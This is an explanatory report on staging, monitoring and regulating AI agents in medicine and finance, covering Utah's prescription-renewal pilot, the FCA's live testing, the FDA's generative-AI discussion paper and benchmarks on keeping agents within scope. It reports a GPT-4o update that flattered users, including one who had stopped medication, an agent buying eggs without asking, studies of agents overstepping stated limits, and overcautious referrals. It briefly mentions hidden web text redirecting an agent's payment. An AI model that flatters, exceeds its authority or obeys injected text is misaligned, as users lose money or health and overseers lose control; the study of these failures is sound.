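Test pilots take a new aircraft to higher speeds in small steps. Engineers predict how the wings will vibrate at the next speed, compare the prediction with the instrument readings, and only then clear the pilot to go faster. A large mismatch stops the tests even if nothing has broken, because it means the engineers don't understand the aircraft as well as they thought.

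Airlines extended this approach into commercial service. For decades, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at one-engine speed. Under *extended twin-engine operations* (ETOPS), the FAA began approving routes up to 120 minutes away in 1985 and up to 180 minutes in 1988. It generally expected each combination of aircraft and engine to have logged about 250,000 engine hours. In-flight engine shutdowns could not exceed about 0.05 per 1,000 hours for the 120-minute routes, or 0.02 for the 180-minute ones. An airline normally also needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before flying the longer routes.

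The FAA could measure these rates because it counted engine shutdowns, which are far more common than crashes. If each engine shuts down 0.02 times per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of two engines stops in a given hour is 2 × 0.00002. If the nearest airport is three hours away, the chance that the other engine stops on the way is about 3 × 0.00002. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.4 double failures per billion flight hours. This is valid only if the engines fail independently, so ETOPS rules also restrict having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines during one visit.

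In 1995 the FAA let the Boeing 777 fly routes up to 180 minutes, on one engine, from a diversion airport from its first day in service. The approval relied on design work and extensive testing rather than a service record. Boeing could draw on decades of data about why jet engines stop. The maker of a new agent has no comparable data, so it has a weaker case for skipping stages.

### Utah's prescription pilot

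In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions, according to TechTarget. The system handles about 190 drugs for patients who already take them. It asks about new symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and refers doubtful cases to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The drugs it can renew include beta-blockers such as atenolol, so it could encounter the hazard in Task B, where the drug being refilled may be making the user's breathing worse.

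The gates appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

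The company must measure, among other things, how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but the agreement sets no pass mark for any of them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) requires "consistent safety" before the next phase without defining it. Even a perfect record would support only modest claims, because if none of 250 patients had a dangerous renewal, the true rate could still be 1.2%.

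Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. The agreement rate rises to 97% if it counts cases where either physician agreed with the AI. The second review was limited to disagreements, so it could only raise the rate. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious.

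State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which makes the 91% look better. The state has also begun an independent evaluation and removed one drug from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update after about three months, recorded no serious safety incidents and rated the reported disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. It also reported that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse and that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

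Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked in April for the pilot to be suspended. The state refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe without that physician. The Phase Two review therefore matters more than the results so far. The agreement calls for physicians to review all 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10%. If ten of those patients received a dangerous renewal, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten.

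The pilot was still in Phase One after seven months. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has nevertheless widened the experiment to three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### Live tests at British banks

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises a looser kind of staging. In AI Live Testing, firms try AI systems on real customers with help from the FCA and Advai, a company that tests AI. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires a firm to have a well-developed prototype and some test results before it joins. The firm and the regulator first discuss the system and its risks, then check whether the firm's tests and monitoring address those risks. After that, the firm monitors the system in live use, typically for about six months. The regulator can end a firm's participation at any time, but the terms don't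 set a number of cases or an error limit for all firms, and taking part doesn't certify the system.

The FCA's tests cover the whole system, including its controls and the people overseeing it. Towers (2026) explains in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA thinks a model's risks can be understood only in a specific use. The first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The second group began in April 2026 and includes Barclays, UBS and GoCardless, with uses such as investment support and payments by agents. Testing runs until the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so there are no results yet.

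Banks have mostly described plans. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers, and that Lloyds had announced a pilot with its own employees. Employees are a sensible first group because the bank can easily reach them and correct mistakes. But they probably understand money better than many customers, so a good result wouldn't show how a confused customer would fare.

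### A staged plan for Task A

Shadow mode suits an adviser better than an agent that operates websites. Software can save an adviser's answer without showing it to the user, but a website shows its next page only after somebody clicks. In Task A, the agent can fill in a real form up to the last button, and software can then discard the form, but this doesn't show how the agent would have handled the next page.

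Suppose the maker starts with a product that handles only retirement transfers, after 30,000 clean practice runs. Software outside the model blocks any form that doesn't name the user's own new account. The maker could then use gates such as these.

| Stage | Cases | Measure | Stopping rule | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: staff make the transfer, and software discards the agent's form | 3,000 | Wrong forms that the block lets through | Stop at the first | Outside retirement specialists |
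| Prepare: the user sends the form | 1,000 | The same, plus users who can't say where the money will go | Stop at the first wrong form, or if over 5% of users can't say | A specialist checks every form first; outside researchers question the users |
| Act after approval, up to $10,000 | 10,000 | Money missing from the new account after 14 days | Stop at the first case the agent caused | Specialists check every form within a day |
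| Act after approval, any amount | 30,000 | The same | The same | Software compares both accounts; specialists check every shortfall and 5% of the rest |

Each gate limits what can go wrong in later stages. An agent that passes 3,000 shadow cases could still make one wrong payout in 1,000 transfers, so the 10,000 small transfers could include about ten. On a $10,000 payout, the additional tax on the withheld money would be $200, so ten uncorrected mistakes would cost $2,000, which the maker could easily repay. With $180,000 accounts, ten mistakes would cost $36,000. The cap also limits the loss if money reaches a stranger's account.

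Stopping at the first failure is strict, since an agent that gets one transfer in 100,000 wrong would still fail the last gate about a quarter of the time. After a failure, the maker has to find the cause, fix it, restart that stage and repeat any earlier stages the fix could affect. The plan has no stage at which the agent acts alone, because people rarely move their retirement savings and have little reason to give it standing permission to do so.

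### A staged plan for Task B

The stages for breathlessness rely more on clinicians, and the third gate is the randomised trial described in the evidence on users' decisions. The numbers are again based on the assumption that one in 100 users has an emergency.

| Stage | Cases | Measure | Stopping rule | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow: the agent reads calls that helpline nurses handle | 30,000 calls, about 300 of them emergencies | Emergencies in which the agent advises waiting | Stop at the first | Two emergency doctors who haven't seen the agent's advice |
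| Supervised: a nurse approves each answer before the user sees it | 2,000 conversations | Answers the nurse makes more urgent; missed questions about medical history | Stop at the first missed emergency, or if nurses make over 2% of answers more urgent | Emergency doctors review every change |
| Randomised trial against a nurse helpline | 40,000 people | Dangerous delays in getting care | Stop if the agent's group is clearly worse at a check after every 10,000 people | An independent safety board |
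| Limited autonomy: the agent alone may advise care today, but a nurse confirms any advice to wait | 100,000 conversations | Emergency admissions within three days of advice to wait | Stop if the rate is clearly above that in the trial's nurse group | Outside clinicians |

In the shadow stage, the nurse asks the questions, so the agent might do well only because the nurse remembered to ask about an old heart attack. The supervised stage tests the agent's own questions, but it would include only about 20 emergencies, too few to measure how often the agent misses one. The trial shows whether users act on the advice, which no reviewer can judge from a transcript. If the agent had passed the shadow gate while missing just under one emergency in 100, about two of the 200 people with emergencies in its half of the trial would receive wrong advice.

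In the last stage, the agent first gains autonomy over tasks where a mistake would waste an appointment rather than cause a death. The hold on refills after a new symptom applies at every stage.

### Planning for change

The maker will probably want a newer model before these stages are over. Medical-device makers face a smaller version of this problem, and since December 2022 US law has let them ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the maker describes each planned change, explains how it will make and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For Task B, a plan might allow new questions about lung disease if the revised agent again misses none of 300 emergencies.

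This works best when the agent's maker designs the change. If a company builds its agent on somebody else's model, an update to that model may change thousands of the agent's answers, and the company gets no list of which ones. According to National Law Review, the FDA is considering whether makers should repeat performance tests after such updates. Repeating every test would still miss changes in anything the tests don't measure.

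OpenAI ran into this limit in 2025. On April 25, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, that made it noticeably more inclined to flatter and agree with users. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. In another, it encouraged someone to spend $30,000 on a joke business idea. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

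OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small live comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for excessive agreement and released it. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

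The update changed neither ChatGPT's functions nor its intended use. Yet a similar update could alter the advice in Task B if the user writes, "I'm sure it's only the heat." A maker could test for this by giving each new model the same 300 emergencies with and without a reassuring comment, then checking whether the comment makes any answer less urgent. For Task A, the added comment could express enthusiasm for one company's shares.

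### Which evidence survives a new model?

Most of the evidence for an agent's safety applies to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, just as ETOPS approval is specific to a combination of aircraft and engine.

| Evidence | After a change of model |
|---|---|
| List of losses and hazards | Keep, but look for new ones if the agent can do more |
| Review of the blocking software's code | Keep while that code and the websites stay the same |
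| Studies of how users read an approval prompt | Keep if software copies the details from the form; repeat if the model writes them |
| Practice transfers and emergency cases | Keep the cases, but run them all again |
| Shadow comparisons | Repeat |
| Trial of what users do | Repeat, perhaps on a smaller scale if the advice and questions barely change |
| Past incidents | Keep, and turn each into a test |

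The maker can reduce the work of checking an update by running the old and new models on the same 10,000 conversations. If the models disagree about urgency in 3% of them, doctors need to read only those 300. This will find advice that has become worse. It won't find mistakes that both models make, or show how a user would have replied to the new model's questions. The maker should then release the update to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready to restore.

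Staying with one version is simpler during a trial, but suppliers eventually retire old models. Small adjustments need the same care as a new model. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overcautious. If it did, the evidence from Phase One would come from a more cautious system than the one physicians stop checking. The agreement provides for regular updates but has no rule about restarting the 250-patient count after an update.

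The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some British firms also didn't adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. The good practices in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) include managing suppliers closely enough to anticipate and plan for model updates.

### Monitoring and incident reports

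After release, the maker can count near misses, as aviation does. Suppose the agent in Task A attempts a wrong payout in one of every 200 transfers and the block stops 99% of those attempts. In 10,000 transfers, the maker would expect about 50 attempts, of which about 0.5 would go through. If an update doubles the rate of attempts, the rise from 50 to about 100 would be hard to overlook, but the rise in wrong payouts from 0.5 to one would be too small to distinguish from chance.

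The aviation industry learned to share reports of near misses after a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same hill after a similar misunderstanding, and United had warned its own pilots but not TWA's. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. NASA removes names before it shares a report, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Pilots and controllers therefore have a reason to admit mistakes that harmed nobody.

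In the United States, medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in a database, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it because many events go unreported and it doesn't record how often people used a device without trouble.

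Consumer agents have no shared system like either of these. Volunteers collect AI incidents, largely from news coverage, which focuses more on dramatic failures than on errors like a $36,000 tax withholding. Under Utah's pilot, which covers one product, Doctronic must report complaints and any harm it learns of from a renewal, and patients can complain directly to the state. The Paypers reports that the UK regulator now says financial firms' incident reporting must extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

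A confidential reporting system for agents would lack aviation's best source of reports, pilots who know what went wrong. The user in Task A may not discover the tax problem until the following year, and a user in Task B who reaches hospital late may never connect the delay with the agent's advice. The maker therefore has to look for these cases, for example by checking the new account after 14 days and asking the next morning whether the breathlessness has improved. Unlike device makers, it can calculate the rate of such problems, because it knows how many tasks its agent has done.

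Pharmacists, plan administrators and emergency doctors could report what they see, but only if they know an agent was involved. Doctronic has to label each prescription renewal by its AI for the pharmacist. But an agent that uses a pharmacy's website with the user's password may look exactly like the user. The UK regulator tells financial firms in its guidance on agents to work out how they will recognise an agent and what it has permission to do, according to The Paypers.

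## Which regulators can ask for this evidence?

A company could run every test and trial described so far and keep the results private. Safety regulators can usually demand them only if the agent counts as a medical device or its maker as a financial firm. The rules for deciding this differ between medicine and finance, and a general-purpose agent can fall outside both sets of rules.

### Intended use and regulated activity

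In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA infers that intention from how the maker designs, advertises and sells the product. OpenAI's statement that its health feature is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" is therefore evidence that the feature isn't a medical device, but it isn't conclusive. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider a tool's realistic outputs as well as their claims about it. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT, unlike an infusion pump, is a general assistant that people happen to ask about their health, since it also writes speeches and computer code.

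Financial regulators look mainly at what a business does. In Britain, a business needs authorisation from the FCA before it carries on a regulated activity, such as advising someone to buy a particular fund. Explaining how shares differ from bonds isn't a regulated activity, but an agent might do both in the same conversation. Its maker can stay outside the rules by making sure it never names a fund, though users may go on to ask which one to buy.

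### Software that supports a doctor

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency considers whether the software supports the professional's judgement or replaces it.

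This exclusion can't cover Task B, the question about breathlessness, because the user isn't a health professional. The maker would have to argue that it intends no medical use, or rely on a separate exclusion for products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature for personalised wellness recommendations in 2024 and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA first. Advice on sleep might qualify as wellness, but it's much harder to argue that for advice on whether a breathless person can wait until Monday.

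The American Medical Association asked Congress in April to close this gap. It argued that a tool's regulatory status should depend on its function and that a disclaimer alone shouldn't be enough to avoid review, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, and the paper takes no position on whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the paper starts from the idea that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the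 usual testing on a representative sample.

The FDA would score each function on two scales. The first runs from giving information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second is how severe the harm would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares devices for FDA review, repeats the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only gives advice in both cases. Task B's advice would score close to the chest pain example. A refill that the agent requests alone would score higher on the first scale, but its score on the second would depend on the drug.

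In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the scales to ISO 14971, using an agent's independence in place of the probability of harm. This is only a rough substitute, because independence affects whether anyone can catch a mistake but not how often the agent makes one.

The agency would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it count as less directive. It is also considering whether to treat tools for patients as riskier than tools for clinicians, and how to assess conversations that begin with general information and gradually turn into instructions. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a failure, as would sending too few.

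Under the paper's main proposal, the FDA would evaluate a device partly the way medicine evaluates doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision. The first stage, benchmarking, would test the finished product, because instructions, tools and screen design all affect how a model behaves. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups.

| Group | What the FDA would test | A possible test for Task B |
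|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | Does the agent keep reassuring a user whose symptoms are getting worse? |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Does it ask about an old heart attack? |
| Generalisability | Stable results across repeated runs, rewording and groups of patients | Does "short of breath" get the same answer as "can't catch my breath"? |
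| Agentic skills | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, asking a person before irreversible steps | Does it hold the refill? |

The maker would set its pass marks before testing. Graders, including any that are language models, would have to be independent of the maker and of the developer of the underlying model.

The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, would check performance in real or realistic use. The options are old cases from real patients, shadow mode, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and a prospective study, which the FDA doesn't think every device would need. Actors would avoid the problem that Bean and colleagues found with patients played by a language model, but an actor working from a script already knows which symptoms matter.

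Whether an agent passes could depend on what it is compared with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two possibilities, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Suppose the panel misses one emergency in 100 and the median clinician misses one in 20. An agent that misses one in 50 would pass only if it were compared with the median clinician. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would otherwise get, including no care.

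### Less proof before release, more afterwards

The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a trial before release tests only one version of a product, that the cost can bankrupt a small company, and that monitoring finds failures no trial would predict. The firm sells help with this kind of work, but the first and last points are sound.

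The trade would still expose patients to failures that a trial might have caught, and routine sampling could miss them for a long time. Suppose, as before, that one in 100 users who report breathlessness has an emergency and the agent misses one emergency in 50, so that it gives dangerous advice in one in 5,000 of these conversations. If clinicians review 1,000 of them at random, there is about an 82% chance (0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰) that they find no dangerous advice, so the maker would need to look specifically for emergencies.

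Lenz notes that the FDA has said data collected after release could fill gaps in the evidence, but has been reluctant to accept such data. She thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach as a whole would almost certainly need a change in the law.

### Borrowed models and agents

Many device makers build on another company's model and know little about its training or its next update. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send it a confidential *master file* covering, for example, training data, known failures and promises to give notice of updates. Device makers could then refer to the file with permission, but without seeing it. Submitting the file wouldn't get the model approved for any use, and each maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.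 The FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

The FDA discusses agents separately, but mostly asks questions. Some jobs, such as coordinating appointments, may be outside its authority, but it could regulate an agent that controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action. It asks how testing should change when an agent takes a chain of actions with less human oversight. It isn't clear whether the FDA could regulate refill requests, because they can be seen as paperwork or as decisions to continue treatment.

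Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA omits something more basic, an explanation of which generative AI functions are devices. This omission matters more to a company like OpenAI than the ten elements do, because none of them applies to a product that isn't a device.

An answer from the FDA may take years. Covington notes that the agency published an earlier discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years after the plan. Congress could act sooner. Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees, and took comments on it until December 1, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*.

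### What the comments dispute

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, published *GenAI*. One dispute is over the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but objects to tests of general competence. It wants makers to show how a device performs on specific tasks in its intended use. This is close to how a safety case works, and it would suit a product that handles only questions about breathlessness. The maker of a general-purpose agent would first have to define the agent's tasks.

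The Chamber also opposes treating tools for patients as riskier by default. It argues that the FDA should consider how an output leads to a clinical decision and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. That is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for next month's appointment. But in Task B only the user reviews the answer, and Bean and colleagues found that users do this poorly.

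The Chamber also objects to sharp boundaries. It warns that if a slightly more directive answer brings much heavier duties, makers will design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. It asks for clear criteria with worked examples.

Doctors and developers also disagree about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Responses were similarly split when the FDA earlier asked for views on monitoring AI devices. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted no new requirements.

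### Britain's perimeter

The Mills Review, published in July 2026, examined how AI could change retail finance in Britain. It predicts that people will gradually move from asking AI for help to approving what an agent proposes, and occasionally to only watching it act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises six foundations that the review considers necessary for this shift: good data, verified identities for both user and agent, limited and revocable authority, payment systems that accept agents, clear liability, and records that regulators can audit.

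The review found that Britain has no standard way to give an agent continuing authority across several firms, and that existing payment rules assume a person approves each transaction. Without clear liability, firms will probably keep requiring human approval, according to the review. This may protect the firm better than the customer, because people rarely catch a bad request.

The proposed audit record would be valuable evidence. It would include the authority in force at the time, the data the agent relied on, what it did and what happened. A single record could help settle a complaint about a misdirected transfer, and comparing thousands of them could reveal that the same website keeps causing the mistake.

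On November 24, the FCA published a statement for companies planning to offer financial agents. It followed a joint statement on personal AI agents from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, whose members are the FCA and Britain's regulators for competition, communications and data protection. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. According to The Paypers, it warned that calling a company a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation. Activities that may require authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice, and an agent may come to need it as its functions change.

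Authorised firms remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's general standard for how firms treat customers, requires them to avoid causing foreseeable harm. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liability they would take on if they did. It expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial advice, but also wants practical safeguards to support them.

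A customer who gets bad advice from an authorised firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and the ombudsman can order compensation. If the firm has failed, a separate compensation scheme may pay. A user who follows an unregulated chatbot's advice normally has neither option and would have to sue under contract, negligence or consumer law. The Mills Review adds that when several companies take part in a transaction, the customer may not know which one is responsible. The other regulators in the forum can still act. Data protection law, for instance, requires a written assessment of high-risk uses of personal data, but not evidence that an investment suits the user.

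### A US adviser's duty

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is, broadly, anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. An adviser owes clients a *fiduciary duty* to act in their best interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) interprets this duty as requiring the adviser to reasonably understand the client's finances and goals, and to disclose or avoid conflicts of interest. Automated investment services already register as advisers, and SEC staff can inspect their records. The SEC could ask such a firm how it tested its recommendations.

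A company that charges a subscription and recommends particular funds to individual users seems to come close to this definition. The company could argue that its business is general software, and the law on this point is unsettled. Advice to spend less on restaurants clearly falls outside the definition because it doesn't concern securities.

In Task A, the retirement transfer, the advice to leave the old plan may matter more than the choice of fund. A 1975 federal regulation makes someone a fiduciary for advice about a retirement plan only if, among other conditions, they advise on a regular basis, so a single recommendation to move the money could fall outside it. The Labor Department tried to cover more of these recommendations in 2024, but federal courts in Texas blocked the new rule before it took effect.

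### Is the agent's payment "unauthorised"?

Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers made with a stolen debit card to $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it.

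A mistaken payment by the user's own agent would probably not qualify. Either the agent is the user's tool and the user made the payment, or the company behind the agent made it with account access the user had provided. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who lets a relative or colleague use their account is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the customer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. By analogy, a user who allowed a $100 payment would bear the loss if the agent paid $1,000.

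The user would have a stronger claim if hidden text on a web page had caused the agent to pay a criminal, because the user never gave the criminal any authority. But the bank could argue that the user had willingly given the agent access to the account, and it isn't clear who would win.

The separate rule for credit cards also considers whether the person using the card had authority and whether the cardholder benefited. Operator bought eggs without asking Geoffrey Fowler, but he had logged the agent in himself, and the eggs were for him. OpenAI admitted that the agent should have asked, but that wouldn't necessarily make the charge unauthorised.

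Task A mostly falls outside Regulation E. The rule excludes accounts held in trust, including pension accounts set up that way and, according to the official commentary, individual retirement accounts. It also excludes most transfers whose main purpose is to buy securities through a regulated broker. If the agent sent the $180,000 to the wrong place, the user would have to rely on the provider's own promises, the agent maker's terms, or a lawsuit.

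### Europe, and the duty to write a safety case

How EU device law applies to a product also depends on the purpose the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising. If the maker of Task B's agent said it was for deciding how soon people need treatment, the agent would probably belong in the highest risk class, because a wrong decision could cause death. An independent body would then have to examine the evidence before the agent could be sold.

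The AI Act adds duties for AI in many medical devices, but as of December 2026 these don't yet apply. They were due to start in August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay them by up to a year. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models already apply, and they cover ChatGPT's underlying models whatever people use them for. The other regimes depend on a medical purpose or a financial activity.

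| Rules | Evidence the regulator can ask for | Must the maker write a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Risk analysis, tests and sometimes clinical studies | No, but the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps |
| SEC rules for advisers | Business records and compliance policies | No |
| FCA rules for authorised firms | Information on how the firm controls risks and treats customers | No |
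| EU device rules | Technical documents, risk management and clinical evaluation | No |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Model evaluations and assessments of large-scale risks | Not by that name |
| England's DCB0129 | Hazard log and clinical safety case report | Yes, for health software used in the National Health Service |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to requiring a safety case from a company like OpenAI, which signed it in 2025. Meta declined to sign. Companies that follow the code must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The code is concerned with large-scale risks, such as major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so the explanation need not cover harms to individual users, such as lost pension savings or a missed heart attack.

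## Which assumptions of these methods fail for general-purpose agents?

No regulator requires a safety case for a general-purpose agent, but a company could write one using methods from medicine and aviation. Those methods depend on the assumptions that the maker knows how people will use the product, that the product behaves the same way in tests as in use, that one user's failure is independent of the next user's, and that people agree on what counts as harm. These assumptions are reasonable for an infusion pump, but each fails to some degree for an agent that can operate almost any website.

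### A known use in a known setting

Safety engineers normally judge a system in the setting where people use it. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this *downstream* safety. *Upstream* safety concerns a model's behaviour across all its uses, such as whether it can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. A model could pass every upstream test and still confuse a payout with a rollover in Task A, the retirement transfer.

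A general-purpose agent has no single setting of use to analyse. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, writes that developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid naming a purpose, which makes it harder to produce concrete safety evidence before release. A company that builds on somebody else's model can name a purpose, but often can't see enough of the model or its training data to estimate how likely harm is. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, write that engineers who put these models into clinical chatbots and self-driving cars face the same difficulty, because established methods work within a specific context and the models' development can be too complex to fit inside one.

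*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical uses need simpler systems. The automated debt adviser that did well in the FCA's trial is one such system. But a simple program would struggle to understand a user's own description of breathlessness, so using one in Task B would mean giving up much of what the agent offers.

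A less drastic fix is to write a separate safety case for each task. The maker keeps the general model but releases the agent only for tasks that have a case, and the agent refuses everything else. The cases can share evidence about the model, but each has its own hazards, tests and limits.

The agent then has to recognise when a request falls outside its task. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by writing instructions for 21 single-purpose agents and running them on 20 models that anyone can download. The off-task requests were factual quiz questions, some asked plainly and others disguised as the agent's normal business. On average the models failed to refuse 12% of the plain questions and 71% of the disguised ones. Mistral (24B) and Qwen-3 (235B) were among the strongest models overall, but they had opposite faults.

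| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-task requests refused | Disguised off-task requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 99.9% | 76% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 70% | 4% |

If a retirement agent that performed like Mistral received 1,000 requests, 50 of them off-task but similar to its normal work, it would accept 12 of the 50 and refuse about 255 legitimate requests. An agent that performed like Qwen-3 would refuse nine legitimate requests but accept 36 off-task ones. Newer models may do better, and adding a reminder of the agent's policy raised Llama-3.3's overall score by 41%. Answering a quiz question also does no damage. But users can make off-task requests without disguising them, like the user in Task A who also wants to use the same money to pay off a brother's loan.

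A more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within its limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents security-testing tasks with stated limits and found that models of nearly equal ability differed significantly in how well they kept to those limits. It also found 331 violations in runs where the agent never submitted an answer, which checking only the answers would have missed. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) gave computer-use agents 90 tasks that were ambiguous, contradictory or unwise in context. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, pursued the goal regardless in 81% of cases on average. An agent with this tendency would probably look for a way to pay the brother's loan.

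The maker should therefore put the boundary outside the agent where possible. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a gate that accepts, rejects or redirects each request. The paper looks for signals inside a language model that could guide the gate's decision. Limiting the agent's access is simpler. If the agent can reach only the old plan and the new provider, it can't pay a lender directly, whatever it decides. Limiting access does much less to restrict advice, because a model that can discuss breathlessness can also discuss other subjects.

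Scoping by task removes most of the product's generality, since every new task needs its own hazard analysis and tests. A badly drawn boundary can also create a hazard. In Task B, an agent that handled only refills and refused to discuss symptoms would order the drug without hearing about the breathlessness. The safety case for refills has to include questions about new symptoms, even though a user would probably consider them separate.

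### The same behaviour in tests and in use

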